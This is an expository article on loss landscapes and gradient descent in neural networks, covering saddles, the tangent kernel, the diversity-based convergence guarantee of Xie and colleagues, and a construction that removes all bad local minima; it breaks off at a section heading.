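# Loss Landscapes and the Path of Gradient Descent in Neural Network Training

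## The loss, its landscape and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training it means searching for weights that make it fit a set of examples. The training loss measures how badly it fits. Theorists often treat this loss as a function of the weights alone and call it the loss landscape, a surface whose height at each setting of the weights is the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts somewhere on this surface and moves downhill in small steps. The surface is not a single bowl, so gradient descent could end in a hollow far above the lowest point, though this rarely seems to happen with large networks. Since about 2014, theorists have tried to explain this from the shape of the surface, mostly by proving that such hollows are rare or absent. But training follows one path, which depends on the starting weights, the step size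 and the update rule, so a theorem about the surface does not necessarily show where that path leads.

### A two-layer network and its training

The smallest network of interest here has one hidden layer. It takes an input $x$ with $d$ entries. Each of its $n$ hidden neurons, or units, has a vector $w_k$ of incoming weights and passes on $\max(0, w_k \cdot x)$. This function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is zero for negative arguments and the identity for positive ones. The output is a weighted sum over the units:

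$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k \max(0,\, w_k \cdot x).$$

The network is called "two-layer" because it has two layers of weights, the $w_k$ and the $v_k$; a deep network has three or more. Many theorems concern linear networks, which leave out the $\max$ and multiply the input by one matrix after another. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their loss is still non-convex in the weights.

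For $m$ training examples $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, the residual $r$ is the vector with entries $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$, and the squared loss is $L = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_i r_i^2$. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. Gradient descent repeats the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit as the step size goes to zero, a smooth curve that obeys $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. It is easier to analyse, and theorists often prove a result for the flow before they turn to finite steps. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

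A network is over-parameterised when it has more weights than training examples. In teacher-student problems, where one fixed network produces the targets and another learns them, the term instead means that the student has more units than the teacher.

### Minima, saddles and the time it takes to leave them

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss. A local minimum is bad if a lower loss exists elsewhere. A saddle is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, helps to distinguish these, because a negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector. At a strict saddle, the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. At a non-strict saddle it has none, although there are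 points with lower loss arbitrarily close by, because the loss decreases too gradually towards them to show in the second derivatives.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, use the toy loss $(vw-1)^2$. It is the squared loss of a linear network with two weights and one example, whose input and target are both 1. Every point on the curve $vw = 1$ is a global minimum. The only other critical point is the origin, where the Hessian has eigenvalues $2$ and $-2$, so it is a strict saddle. Adding a layer gives the loss $(uvw-1)^2$, which also has a saddle at the origin, but all the second derivatives vanish there, so the saddle is non-strict.

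Neither path gets stuck in the strict mathematical sense, but the difference affects how long gradient flow takes to leave the origin. If every weight starts at one millionth, the weights in the two-layer case grow exponentially near the origin and reach one half after about 13 units of time. With three layers, a weight $s$ grows only at the rate $s^2$, and reaching one half takes about a million units.

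### The tangent kernel

How fast the error falls depends on a matrix that the landscape picture does not display. Let $g_i$ be the gradient, with respect to all the weights, of the network's output on example $i$. The tangent kernel $K$ is the $m$-by-$m$ matrix with entries $K_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j$. By the chain rule, the residual under gradient flow obeys

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{1}{m} K r.$$

The eigenvalues of $K$ (its spectrum) therefore determine how fast the residual shrinks. At each moment, the part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks at the rate $\lambda/m$. If the smallest eigenvalue stays above some $\lambda_0 > 0$ throughout training, the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_0 t/m}$. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero at some moment, the part of the residual along its eigenvector is not changing at that moment.

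$K$ depends on the weights, so it generally changes along the path. In the two-weight example, $K$ is the single number $v^2 + w^2$, which is zero at the saddle and at least 2 at every minimum. In a ReLU network, $K$ depends on which units are active on which examples. If all the units point in the same direction, they switch on and off together, and $K$ has rank at most $d$. Its smallest eigenvalue is then zero when there are more than $d$ examples. Diverse units can avoid this, and Xie, Liang and Song based a guarantee on this connection in 2016.

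### The landscape conjecture

The landscape conjecture holds that neural network training has almost no bad local minima, and that nearly all saddles are strict. An influential early argument for it came from physics. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) wrote the output of a deep ReLU network as a sum over all paths from input to output. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already shown that in large spin glasses the low-lying critical points sit in a band just above the global minimum, and that local minima outside the band become exponentially rare. The argument assumes independent inputs on every path, paths that switch on at random regardless of the input, heavily redundant weights spread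 evenly over the network, and a fixed overall weight size. Choromanska and her co-authors themselves called these assumptions possibly unrealistic.

They also trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units, from random starts, on scaled-down images of handwritten digits. The final test losses clustered more tightly as the networks grew. This fits the theory, but the sample covers only places that SGD reaches from one kind of start, so it would miss any bad minima that SGD never visits.

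Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, found that the spin-glass reduction also removes the targets from the loss, so the loss has the same value whatever the network should learn. He proved that for deep linear networks with squared loss, at any depth and width, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The theorem requires mild conditions on the data (certain data matrices have full rank, one has distinct eigenvalues, and there are no more outputs than inputs). He extended it to ReLU networks only by keeping the assumption that paths switch on independently of the input, which in effect makes the network linear again. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) later extended the linear result to convex differentiable losses, but notes that bad minima can appear if the loss is convex but not differentiable. *Random matrix theory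 and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) describes several of the assumptions behind the spin-glass link as undesirable. It notes that more recent work no longer tries to derive the link and instead uses spin glasses as a tractable setting in which to study gradient descent.

Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, kept the nonlinearity and instead assumed that the network has enough weights. They proved that, with one hidden layer, the loss is zero at every differentiable local minimum if the first layer has at least as many weights as there are examples ($nd \ge m$). The units are leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs. The result holds for almost every data set and almost every draw of a noise term that multiplies the units' outputs.

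The proof folds the output weights into the first layer and collects the gradients $g_i$ as the columns of a matrix $G$. At a critical point $Gr = 0$, so if the columns are linearly independent, $r = 0$ and the loss is zero. The difficulty is showing that they are independent for all weights at once. The noise helps here, because without it a network whose units never cross their kink on any example can lose rank, much as one with aligned units does. Since $G^\top G$ is the tangent kernel for the folded weights, Soudry and Carmon thus proved that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is not zero. They did not give a positive lower bound for it, and the speed of training depends on that bound.

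In experiments without the leak or the noise, the training error of networks with one hidden layer still went to zero once there were more first-layer weights than training examples.

There is also an informal reason to expect bad critical points to be saddles. Petersen and Zech (2025), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, split the Hessian into two parts. The first is $\frac{1}{m}GG^\top$, where $G$ now contains the gradients for all the weights. It has no negative eigenvalues, and its non-zero eigenvalues are those of $K/m$. The second is proportional to the residuals and can have eigenvalues of either sign. When the errors are large, the second part dominates and a negative eigenvalue becomes likely. They present this as intuition, since a proof needs strong assumptions about randomness.

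Without such assumptions, the conjecture's strongest form, that over-parameterised networks have no bad local minima at all, is false. Even a single ReLU unit has some, because when its incoming weight is negative and its input is positive, it outputs zero, and small changes to the weights don't change the output. Less obviously, Sun and colleagues report that for sigmoid units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, some targets give a network of any width a bad local minimum. This contradicts a claim that had stood in the literature for years.

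Petersen and Zech prove a weaker property for networks with one hidden layer and at least as many units as examples. Under mild conditions, a continuous path leads from any weights to a global minimum without the loss ever rising. Their construction transfers a redundant unit's contribution to the other units, then changes the direction of its input weights. It repeats this as needed and only then adjusts the output weights. Because the earlier steps leave the loss unchanged, gradient descent has no tendency to take them.

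### Why the algorithm seemed not to matter

If a loss surface can have bad minima anywhere, finding its best point can require searching a volume that grows exponentially with the number of weights. Without bad minima, as Kawaguchi put it, saddles are the main remaining concern. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) gave a general answer for strict saddles in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*. They proved that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle, provided the step size is below the inverse of the gradient's Lipschitz constant (the largest rate at which the gradient can change).

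Near a saddle, each step multiplies the displacement from the saddle along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by roughly $1 - \eta\lambda$. This factor is below one where the surface curves up and above one where it curves down. Only starting points with no displacement along the directions that curve down converge to the saddle, and these points form a set of zero volume. In the toy loss $\frac12(vw-1)^2$, they lie on the line $v = -w$. Most of the proof extends this local argument to starting points far from the saddle.

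Others soon extended the result. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that are not isolated from one another, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) also covers block coordinate descent, mirror descent and the proximal point method. The approach worked for a family of matrix problems. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) describes many problems with no bad local minima, where an algorithm only has to escape strict saddles.

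Together, the two halves imply that any reasonable descent method, from almost any starting point, reaches a global minimum if it converges at all. Theorists could then study the loss once, without analysing each optimiser separately. However, the result applies in the limit of infinitely many steps. It does not bound the time needed to escape saddle points, and where there are many global minima, it does not determine which one the method reaches.

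### Three objections from 2018

In 2018 Nadav Cohen argued that the approach could not carry over unchanged to deep networks, partly because they have non-strict saddles. Kawaguchi had already shown this for linear networks with two or more hidden layers. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a brief proof for the point where all weights are zero. With three or more layers, the output near this point is a product of at least three small matrices, so the gradient and the Hessian both vanish there. If some small matrix $W$ has a lower loss than the zero matrix, one can split $W$ into factors that are also small, so points with lower loss lie arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is then a non-strict saddle, which the theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover. Soudry and Carmon noticed the same saddle but thought it fragile, because a small random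 change should move the weights off it. The three-weight example suggests that Cohen's objection is stronger when applied to how long training takes. Cohen and Razin obtain their own convergence guarantee by following the training path from suitable starting points.

Cohen's next complaint was that a landscape analysis largely ignores choices that strongly affect training in practice, such as the initial weights and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the statistics of each batch. Initialisation is the clearer example, since normalisation changes the network's function and with it the landscape. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, trained deep linear networks on a regression task. From weights near zero, a network with four layers made visible progress only after about 65,000 iterations, and one with eight layers still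 seemed stuck after 100,000. When the weight matrices started near the identity, both networks improved immediately, even though each had the same loss and critical points as before.

The same paper supplied the remaining objection: extra layers can speed up a problem that was convex to begin with. Take linear regression with two examples, where the loss is

$$\tfrac14(w_1 - y_1)^4 + \tfrac14(w_2 - y_2)^4.$$

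From a start near zero, gradient descent diverges unless $\eta$ is below both $2/y_1^2$ and $2/y_2^2$. If $y_1 = 10$ and $y_2 = 1$, the large target limits the step size to 0.02, and even at that limit $w_2$ takes roughly 2,500 steps to bring its error down to 0.1. Replacing the weight vector with a product of $N$ layers doesn't let the model express anything new, but for small steps it multiplies the update to the product by a factor of $\|w\|^{2-2/N}$ and adds an extra push along the direction of $w$. The steps are therefore short at the start, where the slope is steep, and lengthen once $w_1$ has grown, when longer steps help $w_2$ converge faster.

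On a real data set of 2,565 gas-sensor readings, with the step size tuned separately for each model, added depth greatly accelerated training under the fourth-power loss but slowed it slightly under the squared loss. Adam, a widely used optimiser with adaptive step sizes, was considerably faster on the plain model than gradient descent on the deep one. Depth therefore does not always speed up training, but one clear case is enough to support the objection. The plain model's loss is convex with a single minimum, and the extra layers add a saddle, so the critical points alone would suggest that the deep model is harder to train. A better surface over the original weights cannot explain the gain either, because Arora and colleagues proved that, with three or more layers and a loss whose gradient is not zero at the origin, no function of those weights has as its gradient the updates that training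 the deep model produces.

The geometry still matters, because in the space of all the layers' weights the accelerated path is ordinary gradient descent on a surface. But the critical points alone are not enough to predict its course. Why gradient methods find useful solutions at all, and which solutions they favour, are still under study, and Zhao (2026) lists both among the organising questions of deep learning theory in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*. What must one know about the path, as well as the critical points, to tell whether training will succeed, how long it will take and which solution it will reach?

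## A guarantee for networks with diverse units, and what it leaves out

Soudry and Carmon showed that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is not zero, but they did not bound it away from zero. In *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions*, Xie, Liang and Song (2016) found a lower bound that is better the more evenly the units' incoming weight vectors are spread over the sphere. The bound applies to one setting of the weights at a time, and they left open whether training stays among the settings where it is useful.

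### From a small gradient to a small error

They studied the two-layer ReLU network and restricted each output weight $v_k$ to $1$ or $-1$. This costs nothing in what the network can compute, because multiplying $w_k$ by a positive number multiplies the unit's output by the same number, so the size of $v_k$ can move into $w_k$. Training then adjusts only the $nd$ incoming weights, which together form one long vector $W$. The gradient for a single unit is

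$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} (f(x_l) - y_l)\, v_k\, \mathbf{1}[w_k \cdot x_l > 0]\, x_l,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the unit is active on the example and 0 if not.

Now let $r$ be the residual divided by $m$, with entries $(f(x_l)-y_l)/m$. Let $D$ be the matrix whose $l$-th column stacks the $n$ vectors $v_k \mathbf{1}[w_k \cdot x_l > 0]\, x_l$ on top of one another. Xie and colleagues call $D$ the extended feature matrix. It has $nd$ rows and $m$ columns, and the whole gradient is

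$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = D r.$$

Suppose $nd \ge m$, and let $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_m$ be the singular values of $D$. There are perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that $D$ stretches by these factors and keeps perpendicular. Writing $r = \sum_j c_j q_j$ gives

$$\|Dr\|^2 = \sum_j s_j^2 c_j^2 \;\ge\; s_m^2 \sum_j c_j^2 = s_m^2 \|r\|^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|r\| \le \frac{1}{s_m(D)} \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} \right\|.$$

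Since the loss equals $\frac{m}{2}\|r\|^2$, it is at most $\frac{m}{2 s_m^2}$ times the squared norm of the gradient.

If $D$ has full rank, then $s_m$ is positive and a zero gradient means zero loss. But training stops after finitely many steps, when the gradient is small and usually not zero. The loss can then still be large if $s_m$ is tiny.

For example, take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 0.001 radians, with targets $1$ and $-1$. Suppose that 100 units are active on both inputs, that the rest are active on neither, and that the network outputs zero on both. The two columns of $D$ are not quite parallel, so $D$ has full rank. The loss is $\frac12$, but the gradient has norm only 0.005, because the contributions of the two examples almost cancel in every active unit. The smallest singular value is about 0.007, and the inequality above holds with equality. A rule that stops training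 once the gradient norm is below 0.01 would stop here, although the network fits neither target.

This is Xie and colleagues' main complaint about the earlier theorem of Soudry and Carmon. They also argue that the theorem's exceptions, though of measure zero, might include the local minima. This second objection seems misplaced, because the exceptions are data sets and draws of the noise, not settings of the weights.

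The $l$-th column of $D$ is the gradient of the output $f(x_l)$ with respect to $W$. So $D^\top D$ is the tangent kernel $K$ of the first layer, with entries

$$K_{ij} = (x_i \cdot x_j) \times (\text{number of units active on both } x_i \text{ and } x_j),$$

and its smallest eigenvalue is $s_m(D)^2$. Training the output weights as well would add another matrix with no negative eigenvalues to $K$, which cannot make the smallest eigenvalue smaller. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, made the link explicit when they built their own analysis of training on the same matrix.

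The inequality is therefore another way to state the link between the kernel and the speed of training. Wherever $s_m$ is large, gradient flow reduces a high loss quickly.

### An ideal spectrum minus a discrepancy

$K$ depends on the inputs and on which units each input activates. To separate these influences, Xie and colleagues compare $K/n$ with the matrix $G$ that it would approach if the network had infinitely many units pointing evenly in all directions. For two inputs at an angle $\theta_{ij}$, a random direction has a positive inner product with both with probability $(\pi - \theta_{ij})/2\pi$. Hence

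$$G_{ij} = \frac{\pi - \theta_{ij}}{2\pi}\,(x_i \cdot x_j).$$

By Weyl's theorem, replacing one symmetric matrix with another moves each eigenvalue by at most the spectral norm of the difference, which gives

$$\lambda_{\min}(K/n) \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(G) - \|G - K/n\|.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(G)$ depends only on the inputs. If they were all perpendicular, $G$ would be half the identity matrix, and the eigenvalue would have its largest possible value, $\frac12$. Inputs that lie close together make it smaller. For random inputs, Xie and colleagues treat $G_{ij}$ as a kernel function $g(x_i, x_j)$ and expand it in spherical harmonics, the sphere's analogue of sines and cosines on a circle. The expansion has eigenvalues $\gamma_1 \ge \gamma_2 \ge \dots$, and their lemma bounds $\lambda_{\min}(G)$ below by $m\gamma_m/2$. The bound is better when the $\gamma_m$ decay more slowly. For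 $d = 1500$, they found numerically that the spectrum falls roughly like $1/m$ over a long range.

The difference $G - K/n$ depends on the actual units. For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, consider the slice of the sphere containing every direction that has a positive inner product with both. The discrepancy of the units on this slice is the fraction of units that fall in it minus the slice's share of the sphere's area. Each entry of $K/n - G$ is this discrepancy multiplied by $x_i \cdot x_j$. The entries are small when the units are evenly spread, and high dimension makes them smaller still, because the inner product of two random unit vectors is typically of order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

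Xie and colleagues summarise the slices in one number, $L_2(W)$, by averaging the squared discrepancy over random pairs of inputs and taking the square root. $L_2(W)$ depends only on the directions of the units, since the length of $w_k$ does not affect which inputs activate the unit.

### The formula, worked in the plane

The average has a closed form:

$$L_2(W)^2 = \overline{k^2}_{\text{units}} - \overline{k^2}_{\text{random}}, \qquad k(u,v) = \frac{\pi - \angle(u,v)}{2\pi}.$$

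Here $\angle(u,v)$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$, and $k(w_i, w_j)$ is the share of all possible inputs that activate both units. The first term is the mean of $k^2$ over all $n^2$ ordered pairs of units, including each unit paired with itself. The second is the mean of $k^2$ over pairs of independent random directions. The discrepancy compares the overlap among the actual units with the overlap that random directions would have.

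The expected value of $k^2$ is easy to compute in the plane, although the theorem applies only in high dimension. The angle between two random directions is uniform between $0$ and $\pi$, so $k$ is uniform between $0$ and $\frac12$, and the expected value of $k^2$ is $\frac{1}{12}$.

- Identical units have $k = \frac12$ for every pair. The squared discrepancy is $\frac14 - \frac1{12} = \frac16$, however many units there are.
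- Two opposite units overlap with themselves but not with each other. The average of $k^2$ over the four ordered pairs is $\frac18$, and the squared discrepancy is $\frac18 - \frac1{12} = \frac1{24}$.
- With four evenly spaced units, each has $k = \frac12$ with itself, $\frac14$ with its two neighbours and $0$ with the unit opposite. The average of $k^2$ is $\frac{3}{32}$, which leaves $\frac{1}{96}$.

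In the plane, $n$ evenly spaced units give $\frac{1}{6n^2}$, while $n$ independent random ones give $\frac{1}{6n}$ on average. Random units are therefore diverse, though less so than evenly spaced ones. The $1/n$ rate for random units holds in any dimension, with a different constant (about 0.19 for $d = 50$).

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem assumes that the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, that the targets are bounded, and that $\gamma_m$ decays no faster than $m^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The number of units $n$ and the dimension $d$ must both be at least of order $m^\beta$, up to logarithmic factors. The lengths of the $w_k$ must sum to at most a fixed constant.

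Under these conditions there is a set of weights, filling a fraction $1 - \delta'$ of the allowed volume, on which the loss surface behaves well. With high probability over the data, every $W$ in the set and every choice of signs $v_k$ satisfy

$$L \;\le\; c \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} \right\|^2$$

for a constant $c$. Every critical point in the set is then a global minimum with zero loss. On new inputs the expected error obeys the same bound plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. One can also describe the set explicitly, since it contains exactly the allowed weights with

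$$\frac{L_2(W)^2}{c_g} \le \frac{\ell}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell \log d}{n d}}, \qquad \ell = \log(1/\delta'),$$

where $c_g$ is a universal constant that the paper does not compute. Random directions satisfy this inequality with probability at least $1 - \delta'$, which is why the set fills so much of the volume.

The assumption about the spectrum fails as $m$ grows. The eigenvalues $\gamma_u$ add up to $g(x,x) = \frac12$, so $\gamma_m$ can never exceed $\frac{1}{2m}$, which rules out any $\beta$ below 1. The problem can also be seen more directly from $K$. Its smallest eigenvalue is at most the average of its diagonal entries, which is the average number of active units and so at most $n$. Xie and colleagues need a smallest eigenvalue of order $m$ for the theorem's inequality, which is impossible if the number of units grows more slowly than $m$. They acknowledge part of this problem in their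 appendix, where they say that the spectrum should decay more slowly than $1/\sqrt{m}$ and that the ReLU kernel's decays faster. They suggest higher powers of the ReLU, whose spectra decay more slowly over the range they plot but which give a weaker bound on new inputs. The eigenvalues of those kernels also have a finite sum, so the same limit applies once $m$ is large enough.

The proof also has a gap in how it treats the weights. It bounds $\|G - K/n\|$ with an inequality for random inputs and fixed weights, but the theorem covers all weights in the set at once, which requires a further argument. The difference matters because trained weights depend on the inputs.

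So the stated theorem does not give a usable guarantee for large data sets. The decomposition into an ideal spectrum and a discrepancy is still correct, and it applies at a random start without the assumption on $\beta$. Du and colleagues proved that $\lambda_0 = \lambda_{\min}(G)$ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. With on the order of $\frac{m^2}{\lambda_0^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}$ random units, the smallest eigenvalue of $K/n$ is at least $\frac34\lambda_0$ with probability $1-\delta$. This result needs many more units than the 2016 theorem stated, but it shows that training can begin with a well-conditioned kernel.

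Spacing units evenly over the whole sphere is also not always best. Xie and colleagues point out that a unit that is active on all inputs, or on none, doesn't help tell them apart. For instance, if all the inputs have only positive entries, a unit with only positive weights is active on all of them. They drew 3,000 such inputs and compared units spread over the whole sphere with units spread over the part where each unit separates some inputs from others. In four dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of the ideal matrix rose from 0.00040 to 0.00054 when the units were restricted to that part. In six and seven dimensions they found no difference, because the share of the sphere where units don't separate any inputs shrinks rapidly as the dimension grows.

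### What the experiments measured

The proof does not involve training, so Xie and colleagues ran simulations to see where training ends up. They generated targets with a network of 50 units on 50-dimensional inputs, then trained networks of various widths to reproduce them, using SGD with batches of 100 and a step size of 0.1 for 5,000 iterations. As the width $n$ grew, the squared discrepancy of the trained units fell at a rate between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1}$, closer to $n^{-1}$.

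They read this as a sign that SGD finds solutions with reasonable discrepancy. The result rules out the worst case, in which all the units align and the discrepancy does not fall with width. It also compares well with the condition for the good set, whose right-hand side falls like $n^{-1/2}$ in wide networks. But without a value for $c_g$, we can't use the rate to establish that a particular network is in the set. Random units follow $n^{-1}$ exactly on average, so a slower rate suggests that training reduced diversity somewhat relative to a random draw, and more so in wider networks. The measurements come from the end of training, on data generated by another small network, so they do not show whether diversity dipped earlier in training.

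The closed formula also suggests a regulariser, a penalty that one adds to the loss to favour some solutions over others. The proposed penalty is the average overlap between different units,

$$R(W) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} k(w_i, w_j)^2.$$

To check how $R$ relates to the kernel, they drew 20 random sets of 100 units in 100 dimensions, computed the smallest singular value of $D$ on 3,000 inputs, and then adjusted the units to minimise $R$. Lower values of $R$ accompanied larger singular values, as the theory predicts. The test involved no targets and no training on a task.

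Xie and colleagues next trained networks with the penalty. They generated the targets with a network of 100 units on 100-dimensional inputs, then trained networks of four sizes to fit them, using 300,000 iterations of SGD with momentum. They tried four penalty strengths and reported the best. The table gives mean errors over five runs in units of $10^{-5}$, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Units | Training error, no penalty | Training error, penalty | Test error, no penalty | Test error, penalty |
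|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.42 (5.86) | 11.32 (1.77) | 14.80 (5.36) | 10.63 (1.58) |
| 150 | 1.79 (0.45) | 1.07 (0.84) | 1.86 (0.50) | 1.13 (0.99) |
| 200 | 0.38 (0.27) | 0.50 (0.51) | 0.44 (0.35) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| 300 | 0.39 (0.39) | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.44 (0.40) | 0.12 (0.07) |

The penalty helped at three of the four sizes. With only five runs each, none of the gaps reaches twice its standard error, and the comparison favours the penalised networks because it uses the best of four penalty strengths. Width made a much bigger difference. Without any penalty, going from 100 to 200 units cut the training error by a factor of about 40.

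On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the penalty lowered the test error at every network size tested. The error fell from 3.39% to 3.22% with 200 units, from 3.08% to 2.90% with 400, from 2.67% to 2.62% with 600, and from 2.90% to 2.45% with 800. All but the last of these drops are about as large as the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, or smaller.

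Adding a penalty $R$ on overlap, with strength $\mu$, also changes the critical points. At a critical point of $L + \mu R$, the gradient of $L$ equals $-\mu\nabla R$ and need not be zero, so the bound allows a residual of up to $\mu\|\nabla R\|/s_m(D)$. Diverse units make $s_m(D)$ larger, but the penalty can prevent the network from reaching a perfect fit.

*Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy* (2018) overlooks this point. It proposes another penalty that spreads units over the sphere, and justifies it partly by citing the 2016 theorem as proof that diversity "can effectively eliminate the spurious local minima". Even if the theorem held as stated, it would apply to critical points of the loss without the penalty.

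### Does training stay in the good set?

The theorem covers nearly all the volume of weight space, but training does not pick its end point at random by volume. When $D$ has full rank, the weights that fit $m$ examples exactly form a surface with $m$ fewer dimensions than the whole space, and such a surface has no volume. Every solution that training could reach might therefore lie in the small part of the space that the theorem leaves out, without contradicting the theorem.

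Xie and colleagues suggest, without proof, that randomly drawn weights land in the good set and "would stay inside during training", and they offer this as a possible reason why random starts work in practice. Later in the paper they write that it is still unclear whether the solutions of gradient descent lie in the set, and they describe their analysis as "independent of the actual algorithm". Du and colleagues note that the 2016 paper also has no result on how fast the gradient becomes small.

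For gradient flow, one property of the path would settle both matters. Write $K(t)$ for the tangent kernel at time $t$. When its smallest eigenvalue varies, the exponential bound on the loss takes the form

$$L(t) \;\le\; L(0)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{m}\int_0^t \lambda_{\min}(K(s))\, ds\right).$$

The open question is therefore whether the smallest eigenvalue of $K(t)$ stays above some fixed $\lambda_0 > 0$ throughout training. This condition is sufficient for training to succeed, but not necessary. The eigenvalue may briefly reach zero or decline slowly, as long as its integral over time grows without limit. Training can also succeed when the integral stays finite, if the residual has little weight along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. But if the eigenvalue collapses and the residual has weight along those eigenvectors, training stalls before the error is eliminated.

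Either outcome is plausible. In very wide networks the units barely move, and Du and colleagues used this to show that the kernel keeps the good properties it has at initialization. But two units with the same output sign that are active on the same examples receive the same gradient. If they start from very small weights, these identical updates can soon outweigh their initial difference and leave them pointing in nearly the same direction.

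Proving that the eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero is awkward because the argument tends to be circular. As Zhao explains, one needs a well-conditioned kernel to show that the loss falls, a falling loss to show that the weights move little, and small movement to show that the kernel stays well conditioned. The usual remedy is to assume stability up to some time, derive a tighter limit on the movement than the assumption required, and conclude that the stable period never ends. This works only if the weights can reach a solution by moving a little.

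Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, found a route that does not need the weights to stay near their start. They analyse gradient flow with two additions, constant random noise and a weak pull towards zero. They match these so that, if the loss were absent, the weights would keep their initial Gaussian distribution forever. For this process they prove a general inequality. If $A$ is any event, such as the kernel having a very small eigenvalue, then at every time $t$ and for any $\alpha > 1$,

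$$P_t(A) \;\le\; C_\alpha\, P_0(A)^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}, \qquad C_\alpha = \left(\mathbb{E}\, e^{2(\alpha-1)L(0)/T}\right)^{1/(2\alpha)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise, and the expectation is over the random start. So an event that is rare enough among random weights remains rare throughout training. This is the kind of step from volume to path that the 2016 argument lacked.

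When $T$ is low, however, $\alpha$ has to be close to 1 to keep $C_\alpha$ moderate. The exponent $1 - 1/\alpha$ is then close to zero, so the bad event must be extraordinarily unlikely at the start, which requires a very wide network. In their theorem, the width of each layer grows at least in proportion to $m/T$, up to logarithmic factors, and $T$ must be no more than about $1/m$, even for well-separated inputs. The expected loss then falls exponentially, but only to a floor that depends on the noise. For shallow networks, they also prove convergence to zero loss if the noise is eventually switched off. The proof requires smooth activation functions, with a bounded one in the last hidden layer, which excludes the ReLU. For plain gradient descent on the networks that Xie and colleagues studied, the answer still depends on the width, the data and the starting weights.

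## Losses with no bad local minima on which gradient descent can fail

A landscape theorem can cover every network in existence and still give gradient descent no help. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, gave the shortest example. They take any loss $L(\theta)$ whose lowest value is zero, and add two parameters $a$ and $b$ and a constant $\lambda > 0$:

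$$\tilde L(\theta, a, b) = L(\theta)\left(1 + (a e^b - 1)^2\right) + \lambda a^2.$$

The new loss has no bad local minima, whatever $L$ looks like. $L$ need not even come from a neural network.

### Bad minima at infinity

The proof needs only the derivatives with respect to the two new parameters:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial a} = 2L(\theta)(ae^b - 1)e^b + 2\lambda a, \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial b} = 2L(\theta)(ae^b - 1)\,a e^b.$$

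At a critical point, both derivatives are zero. Multiplying the first by $a$ and subtracting the second gives $2\lambda a^2 = 0$, so $a = 0$. With $a = 0$, the first one equals $-2L(\theta)e^b$, which is zero only if $L(\theta) = 0$. So at every critical point of the new loss, $\theta$ is a global minimum of the old one. This is stronger than the usual landscape theorem because it also rules out saddles with loss above zero.

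Now suppose $\theta$ sits at a bad local minimum of $L$ with loss $\ell > 0$. For a given $b$, the best choice of $a$ brings the new loss down to

$$\ell + \frac{\ell\lambda}{\ell e^{2b} + \lambda}.$$

This value falls towards $\ell$ as $b$ grows, but never reaches it. With $\ell = \lambda = 1$, it is 1.5 at $b = 0$, about 1.0025 at $b = 3$ and about 1.00005 at $b = 5$. The bad minimum has moved to $b = \infty$, where it no longer counts as a local minimum, but gradient flow still moves towards it.

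The gradient of the new loss with respect to the weights $\theta$ is $\left(1 + (ae^b-1)^2\right)\nabla L(\theta)$, a positive multiple of the old gradient. Under gradient flow, $\theta$ therefore follows the same curve as on the original loss, at a different speed, and approaches the same bad minimum. Because $b$ grows only like half the logarithm of time, its divergence would look like an ordinary plateau in a training run.

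### The added-neuron theorems

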